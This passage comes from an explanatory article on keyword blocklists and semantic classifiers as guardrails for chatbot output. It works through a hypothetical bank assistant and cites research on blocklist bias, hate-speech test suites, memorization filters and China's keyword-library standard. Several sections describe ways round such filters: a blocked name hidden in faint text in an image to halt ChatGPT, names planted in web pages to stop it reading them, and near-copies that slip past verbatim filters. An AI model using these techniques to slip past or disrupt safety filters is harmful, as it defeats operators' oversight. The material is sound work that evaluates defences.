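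Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* calls much of this speculation. Zittrain had not threatened to sue or asked for a block, and he didn't know why his name was on the list. When Ars Technica tried the name of Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI for defamation, it did not stop ChatGPT. Complaints may well explain some of the blocks, but not all of them.

Blocking Brian Hood's name may have been meant to prevent false claims about him, but it also prevented true ones, including that he was the whistleblower. It affected everyone else with that name too. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list that included a student named David Mayer. An exemption doesn't help when two people have exactly the same name. OpenAI could only remove the entry, which also removed any protection for the person it may have been meant for.

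Other people can also trigger a filter like this on purpose. Riley Goodside of Scale AI put "David Mayer" in faint letters on an image of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A user who hadn't noticed the letters wouldn't have known why. Ars Technica suggests that a website could also include a blocked name in its text to prevent ChatGPT from reading the page.

### Phrases that a text mentions or denies

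Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "The bank is closed" uses the word "bank", while "'Bank' has four letters" mentions it. Someone who says a fund offers a "guaranteed return" is making a promise, but someone who asks what the phrase means or warns against it is not.

For example, a customer of the bank has received an offer from a stranger and asks the assistant, "Is 'guaranteed return' a sign of fraud?" The bank's rule checks only the assistant's replies, so the question gets through. The assistant writes, "Yes. Be wary of anyone who offers you a guaranteed return." The filter detects the banned phrase and replaces this warning with the bank's fixed reply, even though the rule was meant to protect customers from misleading promises.

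The bank might exempt the phrase when it is in quotation marks. That would permit the customer's question, but the assistant's answer has no quotation marks and would still trigger the filter. The exemption would also let through a reply such as "Our fund has a 'guaranteed return' of 6%", even though it is a promise.

A longer entry works somewhat better. "Guaranteed return of" matches "a guaranteed return of 6% a year" but not the question about fraud or the answer. However, it misses "This fund has a guaranteed return" and still flags "Nobody can offer you a guaranteed return of 10%."

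Negation causes similar problems. Suppose the filter ignores "risk-free" if "no", "not" or "never" comes before it with at most two words in between:

| Text | Makes a promise? | Filter with the negation rule |
|---|---|---|
| No investment is risk-free. | No | Correctly ignores it |
| Not one of our funds is risk-free. | No | Wrongly fires |
| No doubt it's risk-free. | Yes | Wrongly ignores it |

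Allowing five words in between would fix the second row, but not the third. Distinguishing "no investment" from "no doubt" depends on what "no" applies to, and counting words doesn't show that.

A narrower remedy is for the bank to approve one sentence, such as "No investment is risk-free", and have the filter delete that exact sentence from its copy of the reply before searching for banned phrases. This is fairly safe because the bank has already read the sentence. It fails when the assistant rewords the warning, so it works best if the bank's software, rather than the assistant, adds the sentence to replies.

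### Whose text the list removes

Some words that began as insults are now ordinary among the people they were once used against. In one tweet from Davidson and colleagues' study, a gay man was pleased to see "an openly queer actor" in the lead role of a major film. A filter that banned "queer" would treat his tweet the same as one that used the word as an insult.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined the effect of a word list on a much larger scale, in C4, a collection of web pages used to train language models such as Google's T5. C4's creators had removed every page containing a word from a list originally compiled to keep obscene suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The filter screened training data rather than prompts or replies, but it worked in the same way as a phrase filter that blocks.

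The researchers compared C4 with a version that had not gone through the word list. They estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model based on 60 million tweets and US census data. The list had removed these shares of pages:

| Most likely dialect | Pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

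The filter removed pages in African American English at almost seven times the rate of pages in White-aligned English. These are removal rates, not false-positive rates, because the researchers didn't establish how many of the pages in each dialect were harmless. The dialect model was built from tweets, so it may also misidentify the dialect of some web pages.

Two further checks indicate how much harmless text the list removed. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary, and only 31% of the pages were in largely sexual groups. Other groups covered subjects such as medicine, science, law and politics. The researchers also read a random sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual, so most of these removals were correct,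 but some of the removed pages were about subjects such as same-sex marriage.

The sizes of the two versions suggest that longer pages are more likely to be removed. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or 8%, but those pages contained 42 of the 198 billion words and punctuation marks, or 21%. A removed page was on average more than three times as long as one that stayed. A long page has more chances to contain a listed word, though sexual pages may also be longer. Length matters for a chatbot's replies too. If one harmless sentence in 1,000 contains a banned phrase, a filter will fire on about 0.3% of three-sentence replies and 3.9% of forty-sentence replies.

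Dodge and colleagues advise against using blocklists to build training datasets. An operator who wants to block an insult but allow its use within the group it targets can't do this with an exemption, because the word is the same in both cases. The rule would have to depend on who wrote the text, which the researchers say is infeasible and ethically questionable to determine for the pages in C4.

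### When prohibited messages are rare

Precision falls when prohibited messages are rare, as the bank's earlier count showed. Suppose the assistant now writes 100,000 messages, of which 500 are prohibited. The filter catches 300 of those and wrongly flags 2% of the other 99,500, which is 1,990 messages. Only 300 of the 2,290 flagged messages are prohibited, so the filter's precision is about 13%.

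In general, if *b* is the share of messages that are prohibited (the base rate), *r* is the recall and *q* is the share of permitted messages on which the filter fires, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *q*(1 − *b*))

Here *b* = 0.005, *r* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.02. The permitted messages outnumber the prohibited ones by 199 to 1, so a small *q* has a large effect. The table shows what the bank would gain from different improvements:

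| Improvement | Prohibited messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 1,990 | 13% |
| Catch every prohibited message | 500 | 1,990 | 20% |
| Remove half of the false alarms | 300 | 995 | 23% |
| Remove 85% of the false alarms | 300 | 299 | 50% |

Whole-word matching could achieve the result in the last row only if nearly all the false alarms came from banned phrases matching inside longer words. That is unlikely for the bank, because its assistant will write far more warnings that no investment is "risk-free" than sentences containing "unguaranteed return".

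A rule with 13% precision is poor for blocking messages, because about seven out of eight blocks are mistakes. It is more useful for choosing which messages a person should read, because a flagged message is about 26 times as likely to be prohibited as a random one. A random message has a 0.5% chance of being prohibited.

### Trials and human review

An operator can use a detect-only trial to learn which of the six causes matter, though the trial doesn't remove any of them. The bank could read a random 200 of its 2,290 flagged messages and would expect about 26 real violations and 174 false alarms. If most of the false alarms came from the sentence "No investment is risk-free", approving that sentence would help more than changing the match type.

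Trials are worse at finding rare causes of wrongful blocking, such as unusual names. If one in 100,000 messages is harmless and contains a particular surname, a trial of 10,000 messages has only about a one-in-ten chance of including such a message. The bank would still need a way for customers to report wrongly blocked messages after the trial.

A human reviewer could in principle recognise every cause in the table, although judging use within a group may require knowing who the writer is. The main obstacle is time. Reviewing 2,290 messages at one minute each would take 38 hours, about a week's work for one person. Customers also can't wait for a reviewer before getting a reply, so the bank would have to check most messages after sending or blocking them.

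Reviewers who hurry can repeat the filter's mistakes. Copp and colleagues report that the Marine Corps had one civilian employee available for the Pentagon's removals, and that this person had identified at least 10,000 images. If the employee did all of that work in the nine days between the Pentagon's order and the news report, at eight hours a day, they had at most 26 seconds per image, and less if they also looked at images they kept.

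Davidson and colleagues found the same weakness in their own study. One tweet asked why nobody was boycotting the "racist" name "Redskins" and included a hashtag calling to change it. The workers labelled the tweet hate speech, even though their instructions told them to consider the context. The researchers suspect the workers skimmed such tweets and picked out the offensive words. A review screen that highlights the banned phrase would probably make this mistake more common, so the bank should show its reviewers the whole exchange, including the customer's question.

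## Prohibited content that contains no banned phrase

Suppose the bank's assistant writes, "Put your savings here, you cannot lose." This is a promise, but it contains neither "guaranteed return" nor "risk-free", so the filter lets it through. Changing the match type or adding a normalisation step doesn't help, because the reply doesn't contain a listed phrase in any spelling.

False negatives of this kind have at least five causes:

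| Cause | Example | Would more entries help? |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Put your savings here, you cannot lose." | Yes, for wordings that the bank thinks of |
| Implication | "Nobody who bought this fund has ever regretted it." | Hardly, because the words are harmless elsewhere |
| Euphemism or new slang | "This fund prints money." | Yes, once the bank learns the expression |
| Another language | "Este fondo ofrece un rendimiento garantizado." | Yes, with a separate list for each language |
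| Several messages | A customer asks, "Could I lose money?" and the assistant replies, "No." | No |

People who know or suspect that a filter exists also reword their messages to get past it. The bank's filter misses two in five promises even though it checks the bank's own assistant, whose replies are not worded to evade it.

### 16,807 versions of one sentence

The obvious remedy is a longer list. The bank could start with the sentence about savings and write down seven alternatives for each of its five parts:

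| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put | your savings | here | you cannot | lose |
| Place | your money | with us | you can't | lose money |
| Invest | your cash | in this fund | you won't | lose out |
| Keep | your funds | in our fund | you will not | lose a cent |
| Leave | your capital | in the Income Fund | you'll never | make a loss |
| Hold | your nest egg | in this product | you can never | end up poorer |
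| Park | your spare money | in this account | you could never | go wrong |

The choices in each column of the table combine freely with those in the others, producing 7⁵ = 16,807 sentences, all of them promises. A custom list in Bedrock or a blocklist in Azure holds 10,000 entries, so versions of this one sentence would fill it and leave 6,807 uncovered.

In Azure, the bank could avoid the limit on entries by using a single regular expression with five groups of seven alternatives, which would match all 16,807 sentences and stay well within Microsoft's length limit. But it would match only the wordings that someone at the bank had typed in. Suppose each of the five parts of the sentence has ten common wordings, all equally likely, and the bank has thought of seven. The expression then catches 0.7⁵, or about 17%, of the versions the assistant might write. If the bank had thought of nine, it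 would catch 59%.

Shorter entries work better. The last two columns combine into 49 fragments, such as "you cannot lose", which catch all 16,807 sentences. But they also catch "You cannot lose more than you invest", which is true of an ordinary fund and something a customer should know, and they miss promises worded differently, such as "This fund only ever goes up".

Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi (2026), in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation*, write that keyword filters produce few false positives but many false negatives, because synonyms and paraphrases get past them. They state this as background to their work on a chatbot for Japanese export rules and don't measure either rate. The claim about false negatives is plausible, but the number of false positives depends on the list, and half of the bank's flags were false alarms.

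### Hateful tweets without hateful words

Implication is harder to list than paraphrase, and researchers have studied it most closely in hate speech. ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Hatred*, set out to collect tweets that were hateful without using openly hateful words. They began with 4.7 million tweets from the most-followed accounts of US hate groups, posted between 2015 and 2017, and kept those containing words typical of each group's ideology. They then removed every tweet that a classifier labelled offensive, and every tweet that contained a term from Hatebase or from a list of swear words. Three paid workers labelled each tweet in the resulting sample, and the majority labels came out as follows:

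| Label | Tweets |
|---|---|
| Not hateful | 13,291 |
| Implicitly hateful | 4,909 |
| Explicitly hateful | 933 |

A phrase filter using those two word lists would catch none of the 5,842 hateful tweets, because the researchers had already removed everything it could match. The 933 explicit tweets show that even open hatred can be expressed without a listed word. The counts don't show how common implicit hate is on Twitter, since the accounts belonged to hate groups and the researchers had removed much of the explicit hate.

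Trained assistants then sorted the implicit tweets by type and dropped some they judged not hateful. Of the remaining 4,153, 35% expressed white grievance, such as the claim that white people are the real victims of racism. Another 28% incited violence, a category that includes praise for hate groups, and 25% spread stereotypes or misinformation. One example says it is no coincidence that the best places to live are mostly white. A phrase filter like the bank's could not block any part of that sentence without also flagging ordinary conversations about where to live.

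The researchers also trained classifiers on the collection. The one with the best balance of precision and recall, based on the language model BERT, caught 73% of the implicitly hateful tweets in the test set with a precision of 68%. They read 100 of the tweets it missed and looked for reasons:

- 25% depended on how the tweet framed a person or group, as when a headline singles out the religion of convicted criminals.
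- 19% depended on an implied link between two statements.
- 17% used idioms or colloquial speech.
- 15% contained coded symbols, such as a hashtag that abbreviates a white-pride slogan.
- 15% were ironic.
- 11% required common knowledge about society.
- 7% used elaborate metaphors.

Some tweets had more than one of these features. A blocklist could include the coded symbols and perhaps a few of the idioms, but an implied link between two statements has no fixed wording to list. The classifier missed all of these tweets, so the proportions may be different among all the tweets that a word list would miss.

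BERT is an old, small model, so a newer classifier would probably catch more. The word-list result is less outdated because literal matching works the same way as it did in 2021, and only new entries could improve a list's results.

### Testing one kind of wording at a time

A single recall figure doesn't show which wordings a filter misses. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses functional testing, a software engineering method that checks one specified behaviour at a time using inputs with known correct answers. Of its 29 tests, 18 each cover a different way of expressing hate, and 11 contain harmless texts that resemble hateful ones. For example, one test includes "I hate immigrants" and another includes "I love immigrants".

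To choose the tests, the researchers reviewed earlier studies and interviewed 21 people at 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They produced most of the texts from templates, inserting the names of seven groups in turn so that each group appeared equally often. Five people checked each text's label. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers discarded the text and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 texts.

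They tried the suite on two versions of BERT and two commercial products, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. One BERT had learned from Davidson and colleagues' tweets and the other from a different collection. The table gives the share of hateful texts that each system caught in four of the tests:

| How the text expresses hate | BERT, Davidson tweets | BERT, other tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
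|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a strong negative emotion | 88.6% | 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Implies contempt | 71.4% | 61.4% | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Negates a positive statement | 85.0% | 60.7% | 96.4% | 2.9% |
| Uses a slur | 60.4% | 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |

On HateCheck, detection rates for Perspective and both BERT models were 14 to 29 percentage points lower when the hate was implied. The gap is probably wider in real conversations. HateCheck's texts average about nine words and exclude topics on which people disagree, such as jokes, so even the implicit cases are fairly blunt.

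SiftNinja caught only 9% of the hateful texts, or roughly 231 of 2,563. The slur test supplied 72 of those catches (31%), although it contains just 144 of the hateful texts (about 6%). SiftNinja also flagged 81.5% of the harmless texts in which people use a slur for their own group. A word list would produce a pattern like this, but the researchers don't say how SiftNinja works, and it might have been a classifier that relied heavily on certain words.

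The researchers tested the commercial products in December 2020 and January 2021, so the scores don't measure what either company sells today. The method is still useful. The bank could write 20 promises of each kind in its table of causes, add a harmless counterpart to each, and test its filter on them in an afternoon to learn which kinds it misses.

### Other languages, new slang and split messages

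HateCheck consists of single English texts that stay the same over time, so it can't measure the other three causes.

The bank's assistant will probably answer in whatever language the customer uses. If a tenth of its promises are in Spanish, an English blocklist misses all of them, and 60% recall on the English promises becomes 54% overall. A Spanish blocklist may need several translations of the same English phrase. "Guaranteed return" could be "rendimiento garantizado" or "rentabilidad garantizada", so the bank has to list both.

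Insults translate even less well. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the tests to ten languages but leaves out reclaimed slurs and slurs with a harmless second meaning, because most of the languages have no direct equivalent. Native speakers wrote its 36,582 test cases by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). An operator who wants a good blocklist in ten languages will need native speakers too. A bank that can't afford them could detect each reply's language and withhold replies in languages its list doesn't cover, although this would be hard on customers who don't speak English.

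Slang poses a different problem for the bank, because new expressions often consist of old words. If the bank lists "prints money" after seeing "This fund prints money", the filter will also match "When a central bank prints money, prices can rise". The assistant may pick up slang from customers' questions, or from newer training data when the bank switches to a newer model. A list compiled from one model's replies may therefore work poorly for the next model's.

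A phrase filter misses prohibited content that is spread over several messages. If a customer asks, "Could I lose money in this fund?" and the assistant answers, "No", the assistant has promised that the customer can't lose money, but the output filter checks only the word "No". The bank could join the question to the reply before searching, but the filter would then fire whenever a customer used a banned phrase, even in a harmless question. It would still miss this promise, because neither message contains a banned phrase.

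Joining the assistant's own replies has a smaller downside but rarely helps. The assistant might say in one reply that the fund pays 6% a year and in the next, "Yes, that's guaranteed," and no listed phrase would span the two replies.

A system that applies a criterion by interpreting the text can connect separate sentences. HateCheck includes 133 texts that insult people in one sentence and identify their group in the next. Perspective caught all of them and SiftNinja caught none. But a system that handles two adjacent sentences may not do as well with remarks ten messages apart.

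### Near copies of memorised text

Language models can memorise and reproduce parts of their training data, which is a problem if the text is private or under copyright. A developer trying to block this has an advantage over the bank, because they have the training data and can list everything the model might copy. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built such a filter and found that it was not enough.

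Their filter checks each token, a word or part of a word, before the model adds it to the text. If the token would complete a sequence of ten tokens that occurs in the training data, the filter rules it out and the model picks another. The researchers tested this on models trained on the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of text. They stored the sequences that occur there at least ten times in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a stored sequence but occasionally matches one that isn't stored.

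The model could then never write ten listed tokens in a row, but it could still write nine, change one and continue. In principle, 90% of a passage can match the original without triggering the filter. The changes also tend to be trivial, because the next most likely token is often a different way of writing the same thing. Without being asked to disguise anything, the models swapped "and" for "&", changed punctuation or spacing, and misspelled words.

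The researchers also measured how many near copies a filter for exact copies would miss. They gave unfiltered models the first 50 tokens of passages from the training data and compared the models' continuations with the originals. They scored the overlap in short word sequences using BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.75 as a near copy. In the worst case, they found twice as many memorised passages this way as with exact matching. They caution that the cut-off is rough and that a person might not regard every such passage as copied.

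Shortening the sequences would catch more copying, but it would also block common phrases that nobody owns. The bank faces the same trade-off when it chooses whether to ban "cannot lose" or only the full sentence.

#### GitHub Copilot

GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, had an option to block suggestions that matched public code. In 2022, a match meant an overlap of about 150 characters. Ippolito and colleagues turned the option on and had Copilot write a well-known function from the video game Quake. Copilot stopped partway, as intended. But when the existing code used French variable names, Copilot completed the same function with French names, and the filter didn't block it. A programmer who works in French could have received the copied function without trying to evade the filter.

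Copilot also produced near copies when the researchers simply gave it the beginning of a widely copied file. It changed a few capitals, made small errors or altered the white space, and the output passed the filter. GitHub had not published how its filter worked and may have improved it since, so this is evidence about exact matching in general, not about Copilot today.

#### Asking the model to try again

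Ippolito and colleagues describe a simpler design, in which the system discards any reply that contains a banned phrase and has the model write another until one passes. This can let more promises reach the bank's customers than blocking does, though the bank might like it because customers would never see a refusal.

Suppose a leading question makes the model promise gains in 80% of its drafts, and the filter blocks 60% of those promises. Of 100 drafts, the filter blocks 48 and passes 32 promises and 20 honest replies. If the bank shows a fixed message in place of each blocked draft, 32 customers in 100 receive a promise. If the model instead retries until a draft passes, 32 of every 52 customers, or 62%, receive one. Retrying nearly doubles the share because each new draft is another chance for the model to make a promise that the filter misses. This calculation assumes that each draft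 is independent of the last. Telling the model why a draft failed might improve the result, or the model might just avoid the listed words.

### Keeping the list up to date

New wordings keep appearing, so a blocklist is never finished. AWS maintains Bedrock's profanity list, which it describes as "continually updated", but operators have to maintain their own custom entries.

Finding out which phrases to add takes most of the work. In the earlier example of 100,000 messages, about one unflagged message in 489 contained a promise the filter had missed, so the bank's staff would have to read about 4,900 randomly chosen unflagged messages to find ten. At one minute each, that takes 81 hours, and several of the ten might use the same wording. Customer complaints take less effort to collect, but they arrive after the harm is done.

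Someone also has to remove outdated entries. A phrase that was suspicious last year may now be the name of a product, and a list that only grows will produce more false positives over time.

#### China's keyword libraries

China has put numbers on this work. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard with the number GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It mainly concerns generative AI services that can shape public opinion, and DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba were among the organisations that drafted it. It describes a keyword library with these features:

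- at least 10,000 keywords in total
- at least 200 keywords for each of eight risks that the standard groups under socialist core values, such as inciting separatism, promoting obscenity or spreading harmful false information
- at least 100 keywords for each of nine kinds of discrimination
- an update at least once a week

The minimums for the 17 risks add up to 2,500 (8 × 200 + 9 × 100), so a provider can decide how to distribute most of the 10,000.

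These figures are less binding than they look, because they are in an appendix headed "for reference", which offers methods for assessing a service. The standard's predecessor, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, had the same figures in its main text. It required a library that covered the 17 risks and received timely updates, but it only recommended the numbers, using the word "should", and missing them didn't affect a provider's overall result.

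Neither document relies on keywords alone. The main text of the 2025 standard requires providers to check user input using "keywords, classification models, and other means", and to employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Before any filtering, at least 90% of the model's output must be free of 31 listed risks. The model must refuse obviously extreme questions and answer all others.

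Under the appendix, classifiers should cover all 31 risks, and the keyword library should cover 17. The other 14 include defamation, disclosure of trade secrets, copyright infringement and seriously inaccurate information. The standard doesn't explain the difference, but few of these 14 risks have a typical vocabulary. For example, a sentence can defame someone with only their name and an ordinary verb.

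Providers also build banks of test questions, which they update at least monthly. The first bank has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third, used to detect overblocking, has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture and religious belief. Under the 2024 rules, the model had to refuse at least 95% of a sample from the second bank and no more than 5% of a sample from the third.

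The 2024 rules required providers to assess the model's answers to 1,000 test questions by hand, with keywords and with classifiers. At least 90% of the answers had to pass each assessment. The assessment by hand is the most informative, because a keyword check passes every violation that contains no keyword. For training data, 96% of a sample had to pass human review and 98% had to pass automatic checks. The drafters may have set a higher figure for automatic checks because they expected them to miss some violations, but the document doesn't give a reason.

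Weekly updates still leave a gap. If a new expression appears in 20 replies a week and the provider takes three weeks to notice it, the filter misses 60 replies in that time and up to 20 more before the next update. The gap can be longer for models that run on a user's phone or computer. The 2025 standard requires that their output be reviewed with keyword libraries or similar technology, but the library updates only when the device is online, so a phone that has been offline for a month still uses last month's list.

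## Judging meaning instead of wording

The bank's phrase filter blocks "No investment is risk-free" and passes "you cannot lose". A filter that responded to what a reply claims would get both right. The argument for using one has three premises:

1. What an operator prohibits is usually a meaning. The bank prohibits promises of gains, whatever words they use.
2. One meaning has many wordings.
3. One wording has several meanings.

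No phrase list avoids both false negatives and false positives, because a short list misses some wordings and each new entry also catches harmless uses.

### Testing the premises

One meaning can have many wordings; a single sentence about savings, for example, had 16,807 versions. If replies have a maximum length, there are only finitely many of them, so in principle the bank could list every complete reply that makes a promise. But no computer could store that list, and any list of a practical size would miss some wordings.

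Even the impossible list would fail, because the same reply can mean different things. If a customer asks "Could I lose money?", the reply "No" is a promise, but if the customer asks "Do you charge a fee?", it is a plain statement of fact. Any criterion *f*(*x*) that reads only the reply *x*, even a very good classifier, gives the same result both times, so it must be wrong once. The third premise is therefore partly an argument for checking more of the conversation.

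The premise that operators usually prohibit meanings has real exceptions, and phrase filters are at their best there.

The argument shows that phrase lists make mistakes, but only measurements can show whether filters based on meaning make fewer.

### When the wording itself is prohibited

Suppose the bank is secretly planning to buy a rival, and its staff call the deal "Project Quillfeather". The codename must never appear in a reply, because even "I can't discuss Project Quillfeather" would confirm that the project exists. A classifier might well treat that refusal as harmless. Literal matching is the right criterion here because any use of the word is a violation. It also suits passwords and API keys, which have no synonyms.

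The codename has to be unusual for the filter to work well. If the bank had chosen "Project Heron" and listed "heron", the filter would also block replies about the bird. Even with an unusual codename, the assistant could still write that the bank plans to buy its rival, and catching that requires a check that judges the reply's meaning.

People's names are a less clear case. ChatGPT's filter matched names exactly, but if OpenAI wanted to stop false claims about Brian Hood, it was using his name as a substitute for judging what the text said about him.

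Literal matching has three other advantages. It takes little compute, since an automaton reads each character about once. It is repeatable, because the same text gets the same result until someone edits the list, whereas a vendor's update to a classifier can change its results without the operator doing anything. It is also explainable, because the bank can point to the two words that triggered the rule. A customer or regulator would learn much less from a score of 0.83. Rzepka and colleagues call keyword filters extremely fast and transparent, but brittle.

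### A score at or above a threshold

Switching to a semantic criterion doesn't change the form of the rule. It still has a checkpoint, a criterion and an optional action. The criterion now computes a score *s*(*x*) for the text and compares it with a threshold *t*:

*f*(*x*) = yes if *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*

A phrase filter is the special case in which the score is 1 if a listed phrase is present and 0 if not.

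Cloud APIM's *Semantic contains* documents a guardrail of this kind. In its format, the bank's rule could look like this:

```
{
  "enabled": true,
  "before": false,
  "after": true,
  "id": "semantic_contains",
  "config": {
    "operation": "contains_none",
    "values": ["You cannot lose money in this fund"],
    "score": 0.8
  }
}
```

The `before` and `after` fields set the checkpoint, which here is the model's output. The operations are the same as in Cloud APIM's ordinary text filter, except that "contains" means "is similar enough to". The minimum similarity score is 0.8 by default. The default operation is `contains_all`, which requires a message to resemble every listed value. If the bank kept this default, the filter would let promises through and block nearly everything else.

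#### Embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two directions are:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| × |*v*|)

The dot product *u* · *v* multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results. The length |*u*| is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.

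For example, suppose "You cannot lose money in this fund" has the vector (3, 4). Its length is 5, and so is the length of every vector in this table:

| Reply | Vector | *u* · *v* | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Your savings are certain to grow. | (4, 3) | 24 | 0.96 |
| No investment is risk-free. | (0, 5) | 20 | 0.80 |
| Our branch opens at nine. | (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the filter catches a promise that shares no words with the listed sentence, but it also flags the warning. A threshold of 0.9 would separate the two. The vectors here are invented and much shorter than real ones, which have 768 or 1,024 numbers in several of the models that Rzepka and colleagues tested. The false positive is realistic, though, because the promise and the warning are about the same fund, and an embedding can reflect the topic more than the claim.

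Rzepka and colleagues used embeddings to keep a chatbot on its subject, Japanese export rules. They averaged the vectors of 86 on-topic questions, and the system refused any question whose similarity to that average was below a threshold. They chose the threshold that most accurately separated those 86 questions from 86 off-topic ones. The bank could likewise average the vectors of past promises and block replies close to the result. But if the promises differ a lot, the average may not be close to any of them.

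#### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns its criterion from labelled examples. The simplest kind learns weights for words and pairs of words, so it is a weighted phrase list. Larger classifiers are language models trained further on the labelled examples.

Getting enough training examples is often the hard part. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic's researchers generate them from written rules. The rules list restricted and permitted kinds of content, a language model writes examples of both, and the classifier trains on them. The list of permitted content limits wrongful refusals. The bank's restricted list would include promising a return, and its permitted list would include warning that a fund can fall and explaining what "guaranteed return" means.

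An operator can also use a vendor's classifier, which applies the vendor's policy. Microsoft gives "Thanks, I had a blast! You are the bomb!" as an example of safe text, although a word list might flag it. But its example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who has lost a friend to suicide, is having thoughts of self-harm and asks for advice. An operator who sets the strictest threshold and blocks matches in user input would reject that person's message.

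The settings are easy to misread. In Foundry, a "high" threshold flags only the most severe content, whereas in AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters*, "high" is the strongest level of filtering. Microsoft's page also labels the low threshold "least restrictive", although by its own definition that threshold flags the most content.

#### Language models that read the policy

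A language model can also apply a written policy directly, as in Google Cloud's written-policy rule. The operator needs no labelled examples and can change the criterion by editing a sentence. Rzepka and colleagues mention Llama Guard, a language model that classifies prompts and replies and that operators can adapt with instructions.

The main drawback is the computation required, because a large model has to process every text. A written policy also leaves room for interpretation. If the bank forbids "promising gains", the model has to determine whether "This fund has risen every year since 1990" is a promise.

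### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the probability that a reply is prohibited, *M* the cost of a miss and *W* the cost of a wrongful block. Passing the reply costs *p* × *M* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *W*. Blocking is at least as good as passing when

*p* × *M* ≥ (1 − *p*) × *W*

which rearranges to

*p* ≥ *W* / (*W* + *M*)

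If a miss is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. Among ten replies that each have a 10% chance of being a promise, on average one is a promise and nine are harmless. Passing all ten would then cause one miss, which does as much harm as the nine wrongful blocks caused by blocking them all.

Because a missed promise is nine times as bad as a wrongful block, the bank should block some replies that are probably harmless. Its phrase filter had a precision of about 13% in the count of 100,000 messages, but it was still worth using as a blocking rule. It stopped 300 promises, equivalent to 300 × 9 = 2,700 wrongful blocks, and this outweighed the 1,990 wrongful blocks it made. It wouldn't be worth using if a miss were only five times as bad as a wrongful block.

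The action affects the threshold too. If the bank replaces blocked replies with a helpful substitute instead of a refusal, a wrongful block does less harm. Cutting *W* to a quarter of its value would lower the threshold from 0.1 to about 0.03.

The formula needs a calibrated probability, which means that a tenth of all replies with a score of 0.1 really are prohibited. Cosine similarity isn't a probability. A classifier's score may be one, but only when the mix of prohibited and harmless replies is like the mix in its training data. Suppose a classifier was trained on equal numbers of promises and harmless replies, and it gives a reply a score of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1. In the bank's traffic, harmless replies outnumber promises by 199 to 1, so the odds are really 9 to 199, a probability of about 4%. The bank should pass that reply. A reply would need a score of about 0.96 to have a true probability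 of 0.1.

The bank can avoid relying on these assumptions by reading a sample of replies from each range of scores and counting the promises.

### Word lists and classifiers in training data

Two studies from 2025 used both word lists and classifiers to remove dangerous documents from training data. These studies are only indirect evidence about filtering live chat, because few people write web pages to get past a training-data filter, and no user is waiting for a reply while the filter runs.

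#### Anthropic's weapons filter

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They built several detectors, including:

- a list of names associated with such weapons, which scored each document by how densely the names occurred
- FastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words
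- a small language model trained on labelled examples
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, which received written rules and no extra training

The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.96 and the small trained model 0.94. They didn't score the name list, because they had designed it to catch only part of the harmful content. The study therefore can't show how much better a classifier is than a list.

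The test documents were also artificial, written by language models as answers to harmful and harmless questions. When the researchers trained new models on filtered data, the ranking changed. The small classifier worked well alone, but adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step produced a model that did slightly better on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that the definition of harm may be too subtle to convey in a simple prompt. This is a reason for the bank to test on its assistant's real replies.

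Adding the name list to the small classifier didn't consistently help, perhaps because the classifier already caught most of the documents with those names. Filtering with the classifier alone reduced the new model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so this removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. Other abilities didn't drop significantly.

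#### Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used a word list to select documents for a classifier, in order to remove biological knowledge related to bioweapons. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, and further checks reduced these to 6,178. Documents containing at least two of the terms went to a classifier called ModernBERT, which determined whether to remove them. Another version removed all such documents without using the classifier.

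The researchers trained a language model on each version of the data:

| Filter | Bioweapons-related questions | General knowledge |
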